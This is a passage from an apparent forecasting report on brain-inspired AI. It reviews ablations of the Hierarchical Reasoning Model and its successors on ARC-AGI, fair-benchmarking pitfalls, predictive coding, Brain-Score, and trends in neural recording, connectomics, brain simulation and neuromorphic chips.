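In August 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published its own tests of HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden tasks, compared with the 41% that ARC Prize gives for the HRM paper's result on the 400 public tasks. With only 100 hidden tasks, this difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 9-point drop is large but not alarming. ARC Prize would have expected 10% or less from a model that had merely overfitted the public tasks. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, or two or three tasks out of 120.

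The foundation then changed one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Result on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of equal size in place of both modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| One refinement of the answer instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | Score about doubles |
| Training on the evaluation tasks' examples only | 31% instead of 41% |
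| At most 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Nearly the same |

The outer loop mattered far more than the two modules, and it mattered mainly during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher when run with a single pass than a network trained with only one.

Even the 5 points may not come from the hierarchy. HRM calls a four-layer module six times per pass, for 24 layers of computation, while a plain transformer with the same parameters would apply eight. ARC Prize acknowledges that this extra computation might explain part of the difference. The transformer also ran with settings chosen for HRM, and tuning could have improved its score. However, more computation didn't automatically help HRM, since either increasing or decreasing the number of fast or slow steps lowered its score. In the MIT analysis *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, a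 simplified network without the slow module did as well or slightly better on Sudoku and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21.

HRM's normal training set includes the example pairs from the tasks it will be tested on, but not the test answers, which the rules allow. HRM kept three quarters of its score when ARC Prize removed the other 560 tasks and trained it on the evaluation tasks alone. It therefore seems to rely little on general skill learned from other puzzles, and mostly fits each task's rule from that task's own examples.

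It also never receives those examples together with the test grid. Each version of each puzzle has an ID, for which the network learns a list of numbers called an embedding. HRM can't be applied to a puzzle whose ID was not in its training data. When ARC Prize asked about this, HRM's designers replied that earlier versions had taken the examples as input. They said this worked well on larger datasets of the same kind, but that embeddings did significantly better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

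### Successors without the two modules

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from October 2025, replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, it raised the score from 55.0% to 87.4%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested the hierarchy within the new design by giving TRM separate fast and slow networks. This lowered its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 82.4%, even though it doubled the parameters. Like HRM, TRM still has two states, and it updates one of them six times for each update of the other. Jolicoeur-Martineau explains these states without biology, describing one as the current answer and the other as scratch work. The score fell to 71.9% with only one state and to 77.6% with seven.

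Other researchers have since reached similar conclusions about the separate modules. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, retrained HRM, TRM and a later related model, using the same data and evaluation for all three. At equal parameter counts, separate modules did slightly better than shared ones on Sudoku but worse on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a recurrent transformer with one state slightly beat HRM on Sudoku. HRM's slow state did have a recognizable function, since swapping in the slow state from another puzzle shifted the answer toward that puzzle's digits. A brain-inspired part can therefore have a recognizable function in a network without improving the network's performance.

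One of HRM's ideas from neuroscience looks more useful in this later work. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, gave TRM a single state whose channels change at different speeds. Each channel s follows

s ← (1 − a)s + a × (new output)

where a is 1 for the fastest channel and 1/49 for the slowest, and the network reads its answer only from the slower half. With the same parameters, data and computation as TRM, this design reached 92.1% on Sudoku at its best point in training, compared with 88.3%. When all channels shared one intermediate speed, the final score fell from 91.2% to 81.9%. Wang and colleagues had named separate timescales as one of three principles taken from the brain, and here a range of timescales is worth about 9 points. Recurrent networks with several timescales are an old engineering idea, though, and Glass and colleagues don't present theirs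 as a model of the brain.

The loop, another of the three principles, has the strongest support. *Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a four-layer transformer that runs eight times with a plain 32-layer transformer that runs once. Both use the same amount of computation, but the plain network has eight times as many parameters. On the first attempt at ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the looped network scored 40.0% and the plain one 23.75%. The loop's real advantage may be somewhat smaller, because another plain network with the same computation scored zero, which looks more like failed training than a limit of the design. Engineers had also built looped transformers, called Universal Transformers, years before HRM.

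Recursion also seems to matter less when the trained network runs than during training. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that a public copy of TRM scored 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.5% after all of them. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle added 10.75 points. The model scored zero when given the wrong puzzle identification numbers.

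### Where ARC-AGI scores stand

Four later small networks, also trained from scratch, all score higher than HRM on both versions of the test, though the newest of them doesn't have the highest scores:

| Model | Date | Parameters (millions, without puzzle embeddings) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | June 2025 | 27 | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | October 2025 | 7 | 44.6% | 7.8% |
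| Universal Reasoning Model (one attempt) | December 2025 | 14 | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Shakhvalieva's combined design | September 2026 | 13.6 | 59.5% | 11.7% |
| Simpler Tiny Recursive Model | November 2026 | 7 | 50.0% | 8.3% |

None of the four successors has separate fast and slow modules, the most distinctive feature this line of research borrowed from the brain. A forecaster who plotted this table as progress in brain-inspired AI would therefore be counting gains made while that feature was dropped. Shakhvalieva and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to optimization, such as limits on how far each step can move the state.

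Mainstream systems are far ahead on ARC-AGI-2, the harder test. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best competition entry scored 24%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%, at $31 per task, with added software that checks and revises its answers. General-purpose models have improved a lot since then, so 54% is a minimum for mainstream systems today. The small networks still have an advantage in size, but a fair estimate of their cost must include training, because they learn each new task from scratch.

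### HRM as a language model

HRM's designers gave their fullest answer to the criticism in May 2026, with a language model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, trained a version with one billion parameters for about $1,500. They report that it competes with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that used 96 to 432 times as much computation. This time they included transformers that had used the same amount of training computation. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, the results were:

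| Model | Parameters | DROP score |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 1 billion | 82.2 |
| RINS, another recurrent design | 1 billion | 79.9 |
| Deep transformer | 3 billion | 77.0 |
| Looped transformer | 1 billion | 76.2 |
| Ordinary transformer | 1 billion | 75.3 |

This is the best evidence for HRM, since extra computation can't explain its lead. It also weakens part of the case against separate modules, because TRM, which uses one shared module, was unstable in training at one billion parameters.

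However, the brain-inspired design doesn't account for most of the headline saving. Wang and Liu's group trained only on questions with answers, and let the model read the whole question at once. Their ordinary one-billion-parameter transformer, trained the same way, scored 75.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3.5 2B, the comparison model with 432 times the computation, scored 53.0%. HRM scored 9.5 points higher than the ordinary transformer. The training data included large collections of mathematics exercises, which would help any architecture on such a test.

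An independent group, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), tested part of the claim in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*. They trained language models with 730 million parameters on 336 billion tokens, with and without a second state and HRM's schedule of fast and slow updates. They kept the parameters, computation and data constant, and tried the same three learning rates for each design. With the additions, scores rose by more than a point on three of ten benchmarks and fell by more than a point on three others. The largest change was a fall from 29.2% to 22.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

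This doesn't refute HRM-Text, because Huang and colleagues used one shared module for both states, while HRM has two. They were still evaluating a version with separate modules. Until someone outside HRM's company runs that comparison, the evidence that the hierarchy helps in language comes from its designers' own experiments.

Huang and colleagues also found that a plain 112-layer network, with equal computation and four times the parameters, scored 47.6% on the competition problems, well above any of their looped models of this kind. Looping may help when data is scarce because a network with fewer parameters can memorize less, but with hundreds of billions of tokens its main benefit appears to be lower memory use.

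### Learning rules that a brain could use

HRM also borrowed a learning rule, and researchers have tested that too. Ordinary backpropagation through a recurrent network sends the error back through every step, which requires storing all the earlier states. HRM sends it back through only the last fast update and the last slow one. Wang and colleagues argue that this is closer to how the brain learns, which probably relies on recent, local activity. Their mathematical justification assumes that the states have stopped changing, but Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM takes too few steps for that to happen.

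The shortcut lowered TRM's Sudoku score to 56.5%, from 87.4% when the error traveled back through a full cycle of updates. Gao and colleagues varied how many of the eight loops received the error. The model scored 22.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with one loop, 39.5% with five, and 36.25% with all eight. Some truncation helped, but the most brain-like setting, one loop, was by far the worst. Even the shortcut wasn't very brain-like, since it still used ordinary backpropagation through the layers inside each module.

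Predictive coding goes further and removes the separate backward pass. In a chain with one unit per layer, let x_l be the activity of layer l and w_l the weight that predicts it from the layer before. The mismatch at that layer is

ε_l = x_l − w_l x_(l−1)

With the input fixed and the output set to the correct answer, the activities in between settle by this rule:

change in x_l ∝ −ε_l + w_(l+1) ε_(l+1)

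Once the activities settle, each weight changes in proportion to ε_l x_(l−1), the mismatch at one end of the connection times the activity at the other.

Suppose the input is 1, the two weights are 0.5 and 1, and the correct output is 1. An ordinary forward pass gives 0.5 for both the middle unit and the output, so the error is 0.5. Backpropagation carries that whole error back and changes the weights in proportion to 0.5 and 0.25. In predictive coding, the middle unit settles at 0.75, halfway between what the input predicts and what the output needs. Each layer now has a mismatch of 0.25, and the weight changes are proportional to 0.25 and 0.19. Both methods raise both weights, but predictive coding has divided the error between the layers. (The feedback still passes through the same weight w_(l+1) in reverse, so this version doesn't solve the problem of needing a mirror image of the forward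 weights.)

The example also suggests why deep networks are difficult to train. In a chain of 100 layers whose weights are all 1, each layer ends up with a hundredth of the error. The error takes time to spread this evenly because the signal moves back only one layer per settling step and shrinks on the way. If each step corrects a tenth of the mismatch, the first signal to arrive ten layers below the output is one ten-billionth of the original error.

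*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) tested several alternatives to backpropagation and found that they performed far worse on ImageNet. In *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues, 2024), predictive coding matched backpropagation in small convolutional networks, but its accuracy fell as the networks got deeper.

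The depth limit has risen since 2025. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, rescaled the signals between layers and trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers, though only on simple classification tasks. In 2026, Kerjan and colleagues trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet, and it made about 8% more mistakes than the same network trained with backpropagation.

That loss is small, and the comparison is unusually clean because only the learning rule differs. But ten layers is still shallow by mainstream standards, and every language model in the comparisons above learned by backpropagation. We don't yet know whether the loss stays small at 100 layers on a hard task.

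### Do more brain-like models perform better?

Another approach is to compare many finished models and check whether those that resemble the brain more perform better. Brain-Score is the best-known measure of this resemblance for vision. Researchers show the same pictures to a network and to monkeys with electrodes in the visual cortex. They fit a formula that predicts each recorded neuron's response from the network's activity, then test it on pictures left out of the fit. Because neurons respond a little differently each time, the researchers divide the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the highest value that this noise allows. A correlation of 0.5 with a ceiling of 0.8 gives a score of 0.63. Brain-Score averages such results over several brain areas and also compares the network's errors in recognizing objects with those of people and monkeys.

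*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) introduced the measure and found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally scored higher, but the relation weakened above about 70% accuracy, a level today's networks far exceed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reported that the most accurate networks had become worse at predicting neural activity in a high-level visual area.

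Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained over 600 models under controlled conditions to study the effect of size in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. As models grew, their agreement with behavior kept improving, but their agreement with neural recordings improved only among weaker models and then levelled off. A high Brain-Score is therefore poor evidence that a network will outperform today's best.

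Even where the correlation holds, it doesn't show that resemblance causes performance, since better training could improve both. HRM provides a neat example. Wang and colleagues measured how many dimensions the activity of each module uses, with the participation ratio

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. Four equal directions give a ratio of 4, while variations of 9 and 1 give only 1.2. In mice, higher areas of the cortex have a larger ratio than lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25. In trained HRM, the slow module had 90 and the fast one 30, a factor of 3, and before training the two were nearly equal. The designers suggest that this might explain the model's success, while stressing that the evidence is correlational. They measured it on Sudoku, the task on which *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reports no loss from removing the slow module. The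 resemblance to the mouse was real, but the network could do without it.

Experiments that build in a brain-like feature are more informative. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues replaced the first stage of ordinary networks with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex. The networks became harder to fool with altered pictures but lost some accuracy on clean ones. Forecasters of brain-inspired vision should therefore specify whether they are predicting robustness to altered pictures or accuracy on clean ones.

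### What a fair test needs

A fair test changes only the brain-inspired part and gives both systems the same parameter count, computation, data and tuning effort, but each of these conditions is harder to meet than it seems.

Parameter counts depend on what researchers include. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, found that HRM's count of 27 million parameters leaves out about 449 million in its puzzle embeddings. TRM's puzzle embeddings have almost exactly as many, so the totals are about 476 million for HRM and 456 million for TRM. TRM as a whole is therefore only 4% smaller than HRM, although its network is a quarter the size.

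Networks with the same number of parameters can use different amounts of computation, especially if they have loops. When Neri and colleagues added an intermediate state to HRM without adding parameters, the number of calls to the fast module rose from 4 to 24 per pass. Researchers should therefore compare a looped network with two others, one with the same number of parameters and one that uses the same amount of computation. Huang and colleagues did this with plain networks of 28 and 112 layers. Researchers should also count the computation used at test time, including a vote over 1,000 copies of a puzzle.

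A comparison on equal data requires the same examples with the same labels. Glass and colleagues retrained the Recursive Stem Model, another small looped network, on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, and its best score was 20.5%. Its published 97.5% came from training on 3.8 million puzzles, with additional loops at test time. They also found that TRM's code flipped and rotated mazes without recomputing which of several equally short paths counted as correct. Once they fixed this, TRM's best score on mazes was 94.5% instead of the published 85.3%. A rival model trained with the corrected labels and compared with the old figure could have appeared 9 points better because of the labels alone.

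Tuning effort is the condition researchers most often neglect, because they naturally spend more time on their own method than on the baseline. A simple remedy is to give both systems the same number of trial runs over the same range of settings, and choose the best setting on data that the final test doesn't use. The baseline must also be good enough for a difference to show. Neri and colleagues trained with far less computing power than the original projects, and all their models solved almost no puzzles exactly, so they rightly treat the question as open.

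Finally, researchers need to train each system several times from different random starting points. Glass and colleagues trained TRM on Sudoku twice with identical settings and got final scores of 70.0% and 84.6%. The gap of nearly 15 points is about three times the difference between HRM and its matched transformer. The size of a lead also depends on when it is measured. Glass and colleagues' own model led TRM by 3.8 points when each was at its best, and by 13.9 points at the end of training. Researchers should fix the stopping point and the number of runs before they see any results.

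## Trends in brain data, simulation and neuromorphic chips

Benchmarks and ablations measure methods that already exist. Forecasters can get some warning of new methods by tracking what their designers would need, such as recordings of brain activity, brain wiring diagrams, brain simulations and chips that run on spikes. Several of these inputs have grown exponentially for decades, so they are easy to extrapolate, but it is harder to predict whether they will lead to better AI.

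### Neurons recorded at once

Neuroscientists record individual neurons in two main ways. Electrodes detect electrical spikes directly, with millisecond precision, but must be inserted into the tissue. In calcium imaging, a microscope films neurons genetically altered to glow when active. This covers many more cells, but the glow changes too slowly to show every spike.

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording plotted the number of neurons recorded at once in 56 studies going back to the 1950s. The number had doubled every 7.4 ± 0.4 years. They also forecast that it would be possible to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) concludes that this forecast has largely come true. It deserves some credit because few forecasts in this area have been specific enough to score.

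Mineault updated the estimate in 2021 on the blog xcorr, using data from *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) and fitting electrode and imaging recordings separately. A regression that gives more weight to large recordings, most of them recent, put the doubling time for electrodes at 4.5 years. A model with accelerating growth fitted the data better and gave 3.6 years as of 2021. The doubling time for imaging was a little under two years, a pace Mineault attributed to cheap light sensors from the phone and telecommunications industries. Stevenson then redid the electrode analysis with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years.

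In 2024 Mineault and colleagues added newer studies, dropped all papers from before 1990, and estimated that the number of neurons recorded simultaneously doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, a running list of electrode studies, shows a doubling time of about seven years over the last five decades.

The best electrode probes now record several thousand neurons at once, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The imaging record is about one million neurons in the mouse cortex. It was set with a microscope that a Rockefeller University laboratory developed in 2021, according to the university's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*. The record seems not to have risen since. With a doubling time of 1.6 years, it would have passed five million by late 2025, when Zanichelli and colleagues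 still gave a figure of about one million. Perhaps the record was already far ahead of the trend when it was set.

A neuron count also doesn't show the trade-off between how many neurons a method records and how fast it records them. The million-neuron recordings took only about two images a second. A newer microscope, described in Rockefeller University's *Novel tool gives researchers a better view of brain wiring*, takes up to 2,000 a second but covers fewer than 200 neurons. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) warns that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) reported on a study of more than half a million neurons in 279 areas of the mouse brain, but that total came from adding up many separate recordings.

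Zanichelli and colleagues therefore multiply the number of neurons recorded by the number of useful readings per second, capped at 200. By this measure, recordings have improved about a hundredfold since 2008, or doubled every 2.6 years.

### How the doubling time moves the date

If a quantity doubles every D years, the wait until it reaches a target is

years = D × log₂(target / starting value)

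A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a human brain about 86 billion. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who led the emulation report, puts the usual limit for implanted electrodes at 1,000 neurons. Going from 1,000 neurons to a whole mouse brain would take log₂(70,000) = 16.1 doublings, or 119 years at 7.4 years per doubling.

| Starting point | Doubling time | All neurons in a mouse brain | All neurons in a human brain |
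|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, 1,000 neurons in 2026 | 7.4 years | 2145 | 2221 |
| Electrodes, 1,000 neurons in 2026 | 5.2 years | 2110 | 2163 |
| Electrodes, 1,000 neurons in 2026 | 3.6 years | 2084 | 2121 |
| Imaging, 1 million neurons in 2021 | 2.0 years | 2033 | 2054 |
| Imaging, 1 million neurons in 2021 | 1.6 years | 2031 | 2047 |

The error bars on a doubling time leave out most of the uncertainty in the mouse date. The published margin of 0.4 years on the 7.4-year doubling time moves that date by about six years either way, but choosing a different model of the same kind of data moves it by 61 years.

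The forecast also depends on the starting point. Mineault and colleagues expect imaging to reach 10 million neurons in 2035, well below an extrapolation from the 2021 record. Starting from their figure moves the projected mouse date from 2031 to about 2039.

The choice of indicator also changes the projected date. Schons estimates that capturing a mouse brain properly would take 200 readings a second from each neuron, or 14 billion a second across the whole brain. The million-neuron recordings captured about two million a second. Reaching 14 billion would take another 12.8 doublings, which at 2.6 years each puts the date at 2054.

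None of these dates is a good forecast, because the trend will probably reach physical limits before then. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't follow single cells far below the surface, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future. Nobody has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and half the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons.

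### Mapped wiring

The same limits don't apply to wiring diagrams, because researchers make them from dead tissue and can take as long as they like. They slice the brain into very thin sections, photograph each one with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. This proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron, according to Schons, but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

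Few complete connectomes exist. The worm's appeared in 1986 and the adult fly brain's, with about 139,000 neurons, in 2024. Between the two, the number of neurons mapped doubled every 4.3 years on average, and at that pace a complete mouse brain connectome would arrive in the early 2060s. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers have proofread only a small part of it.

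Cost trends lead to a similar conclusion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a connectome fell from $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, halving roughly every five years. Schons calculates that mapping a mouse connectome for $1 billion would require a cost of $10 per neuron, while proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. At the past rate, a hundredfold drop would take about 35 years.

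Schons believes a full mouse connectome is possible in about five years for $100 million, because of three recent advances. Expansion microscopy swells tissue to up to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. Protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own color. Google's PATHFINDER program checks whether two fragments, if joined, would look like a real neuron, which cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

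The third advance matters most for the budget. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading a mouse brain and $200 million to $300 million for imaging it. Dividing the first figure by 80 leaves about $90 million to $260 million. That fits the same essay's other estimate for the first mouse connectome, low hundreds of millions, better than it fits $100 million. The saving comes from a few inventions that no one could have predicted from earlier trends, and it depends on their working across a whole mouse brain, which nobody has yet tried. The US National Institutes of Health has a more cautious schedule, with about a thirtieth of a mouse brain scanned by 2028 and the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

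### Simulated brains

Simulations have reached the size of a human brain, at least in number of neurons. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, from 2019, describes a simulation of 6.04 billion neurons on Japan's K computer and predicts that the supercomputers of the 2020s could simulate a whole human brain. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, which fulfilled the prediction in neuron count. The two results imply a doubling time of 1.3 years.

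The Fudan model was very rough, though. Schons notes that it ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. Its builders inferred the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. A team from the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo and the Allen Institute in Seattle ran a more detailed simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. A chart of neuron counts would show a fall of more than 99.9% in a year, even though the new model was better in most other ways. GeekWire quotes a warning that biologically realistic simulations would still need much more experimental data and model building.

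Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, ask whether the brain's size or its complexity will be the bigger problem from now on. The worm's case suggests it will be complexity. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm has, and the worm's wiring diagram is 40 years old, but no one has faithfully emulated the worm yet. Schons attributes this to a lack of data about how the neurons behave, since even the best recordings last only a few minutes and come from worms that can't move.

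According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the company Eon Systems connected a model of the fly's 139,255 brain neurons to a simulated body in March 2026, and the body walked and groomed itself. The model can't form memories because it has no rules for changing its synapses. In November, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) described a plan to model the human brain and reported doubts about whether it is useful or feasible. Scientists will spend five years collecting the training data, so the project shouldn't change forecasts much yet.

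#### Published dates

*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends in related fields*, by a Japanese group, extrapolates progress in supercomputers, cell-type classification, connectomics and recordings of brain activity. The group estimates that a cellular-level simulation of the mouse brain could arrive around 2034, of the marmoset brain around 2044, and of the human brain later. The method assumes that these trends will continue and that they cover everything essential to simulating a brain.

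Zanichelli and colleagues concentrate on obstacles in their 2025 report, and the dates come from Schons's essay. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, a first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The margins are wide, with costs up to ten times higher and delays of another ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. The human date could therefore be anywhere from the late 2040s to almost 2100. (Neuroscientists surveyed for *What are memories made of?* gave a median of about 2125.)

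The two projections agree on the mouse, but both rely on much the same trends, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. They also describe different achievements. A cell-level simulation could run with guessed parameters, while Schons's emulation has to include changes in wiring and the effects of hormones.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, broadly accepts Schons's dates but identifies learning as the largest unknown. Researchers have well-established equations for how a neuron fires, but not for how its synapses change over hours and days. A microscope that destroys the tissue can't track those changes because it captures only one moment. Without rules for synaptic change, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes and then drift. Faster computers wouldn't supply those rules, so a forecaster should give more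 weight to progress in measuring how synapses change than to the growth of simulations.

### Neuromorphic chips

The largest neuromorphic systems have grown as fast as the simulations. Intel's Pohoiki Springs had 100 million neurons in 2020 and its successor, Hala Point, had 1.15 billion in 2024, a doubling every 1.2 years. In 2025 Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, with more than 2 billion.

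Much of this growth depends on how large a system people were willing to build. Pohoiki Springs used 768 chips and Hala Point used 1,152, so adding chips accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the 11.5-fold increase in neurons. The rest came from the newer chip, Loihi 2, which has up to a million neurons. But IBM's TrueNorth chip already had a million in 2014, seven years before Loihi 2, though its neurons were less flexible. The highest neuron count on a single chip hardly changed in that time. Forty-three copies of Darwin Monkey would match the human brain's 86 billion neurons, and building them would mostly take funding.

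Intel called its billion-neuron Hala Point system a research prototype and installed it at Sandia National Laboratories. The neuromorphic chips that companies sell are mostly small ones for sensors, such as Speck, whose appeal is its very low power use. For forecasting brain-inspired methods, sales would be a better indicator than neuron counts, which don't show whether anyone has found a use for the chips. Repeat orders from companies that have already tried a mainstream chip for the same job would be especially informative.

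### Training AI on brain data

The most direct way to improve AI with these inputs is to train on them. Mineault and colleagues argue that brain recordings show how a person or animal reached a decision, while ordinary training data only show the result. A network that learned to imitate the process might pick up the brain's robustness, such as its resistance to pictures altered slightly to fool a machine.

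Their first step is a "digital twin", a network that predicts how neurons respond to any picture. They combined ten studies and found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve,

accuracy = σ(a log t + c)

where t is the recording time, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and a and c are fitted numbers. Accuracy here is the share of a neuron's predictable behavior that the model captures. To reach 80%, they estimate three hours of recording in the primary visual cortex of macaques, eight hours in that of mice, and 26 hours in V4, a later visual area, in macaques. A single session with electrodes lasts three or four hours at most, so some of this is just feasible. Pooling animals helps a great deal. A model that had already learned from eight mice needed 16 minutes of data from a new mouse to do as well as a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone.

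These figures are for predicting individual neurons. The valuable part for AI is the network's shared core, which has to capture what a whole brain area does and improves far more slowly as data grows. In a fit to one mouse study, a was 1.13 for single neurons but only 0.15 for the core. If the logarithm is natural, going from 50% to 80% takes 3.4 times as much data for single neurons and about 10,000 times as much for the core. The core would therefore need 13 doublings of data, which would take 21 years at the pace of imaging and 69 at the pace of electrodes. One fit can't support a precise date, but it suggests that exponential growth in recordings would bring only slow, steady gains in what AI can use.

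For language and reasoning, Mineault and colleagues recommend at least tens of hours of recordings per person, and ideally hundreds, because the signals are very noisy. Public archives hold around 100,000 hours of brain data of all kinds, but only 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings from animals. A single recording of a million neurons would match that total in 3.3 hours.

#### What brain data has added so far

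Several experiments have improved vision models with brain data, and Mineault and colleagues collected the results:

| Brain data | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 neurons, mouse primary visual cortex | Small gray pictures with added noise | 12.9% to 22.5% |
| 188 neurons, macaque higher visual cortex | Pictures altered to fool the network | 9.6% to 20.9% |
| 102 neurons, macaque primary visual cortex | ImageNet pictures altered to fool the network | 18.1% to 37.1% |
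| 458 neurons, macaque primary visual cortex | Corrupted small photographs | 9.0% |

The gains are large, but they don't grow with the amount of data. The biggest came from Dapello and colleagues' fixed model of the visual cortex, which uses data from only 102 neurons. The tests differ too much for a firm comparison, but nothing in the table suggests that a thousand times more neurons would bring a proportionately larger gain.

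The baselines are also weak. Most of these studies compared their networks with ordinary ones that had no protection against altered pictures. The standard defense is adversarial training, which trains the network on such pictures. Mineault and colleagues compared adversarial training with copying brain activity in a simulation, using a robust artificial network in place of the brain. With the smallest training set, an unprotected network got 45% of the altered examples right. Copying the robust network's internal activity raised this to 62%, but adversarial training reached 68%. Using both added at most one more percentage point, a gain also possible by roughly doubling the computation. In a follow-up on small photographs, the benefit of copying shrank and then disappeared as noise in the activity increased, and real brain recordings are noisy.

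Results outside vision are mixed. Speech models fine-tuned on brain scans of people listening to stories improved at speech recognition and at telling types of sentences apart. Fine-tuning language models on scans of people making moral decisions had no effect, possibly because the dataset was small.

#### Whether data is the bottleneck

One reason to doubt that brain data will matter much is that it costs far more to collect than behavioral data and may not carry much more information. By one estimate that Mineault and colleagues cite, human behavior conveys at most about 10 bits a second, while the best recordings inside the brain yielded about 13 bits a second in a speech task and fMRI scans about 7. Brain data would have to offer more information per dollar, or contain something that behavior can't reveal, and nobody has yet clearly shown either for language models.

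Another objection is that theory is scarcer than data. Gershman similarly argues that no "innocent eye" can see principles in recordings. The worm's connectome gives this objection some support, since its complete wiring data have been available for four decades and have not led to a major AI method. Schons answers that the worm's activity data are still incomplete. This explains why the worm hasn't been emulated better than it explains why no major AI method has followed, because engineers took convolution from far less complete recordings. But one small animal is a weak test, and a mouse cortex may contain algorithms that a worm doesn't have.

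The LessWrong post quantifies the skeptical view, estimating that investing $100 million in emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI's progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. The estimate comes from an appendix that the author says was mostly written by Claude, and it depends on a guess about how much neuroscience contributes, which is the point in dispute.

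A forecaster could measure that contribution more directly by repeating one experiment every year. The experiment would add a fixed number of hours of the best brain recordings to the strongest available method, then compare the gain with that from spending the same money on computation. Growth in recordings now mainly predicts progress in neuroscience, but it would become a leading indicator of better AI if brain data began to produce the larger gain.

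## What experts and forecasters expect

Trends in brain data can't show whether that data will improve AI, so forecasters also have to rely on expert judgement. As of 2026, nobody seems to have polled a large group of experts on when brain-inspired methods will match mainstream deep learning. Researchers have instead asked related questions, such as which approaches will lead to human-level AI, whether scaling will be enough, and when someone will emulate a brain.

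### Which approaches AI researchers picked

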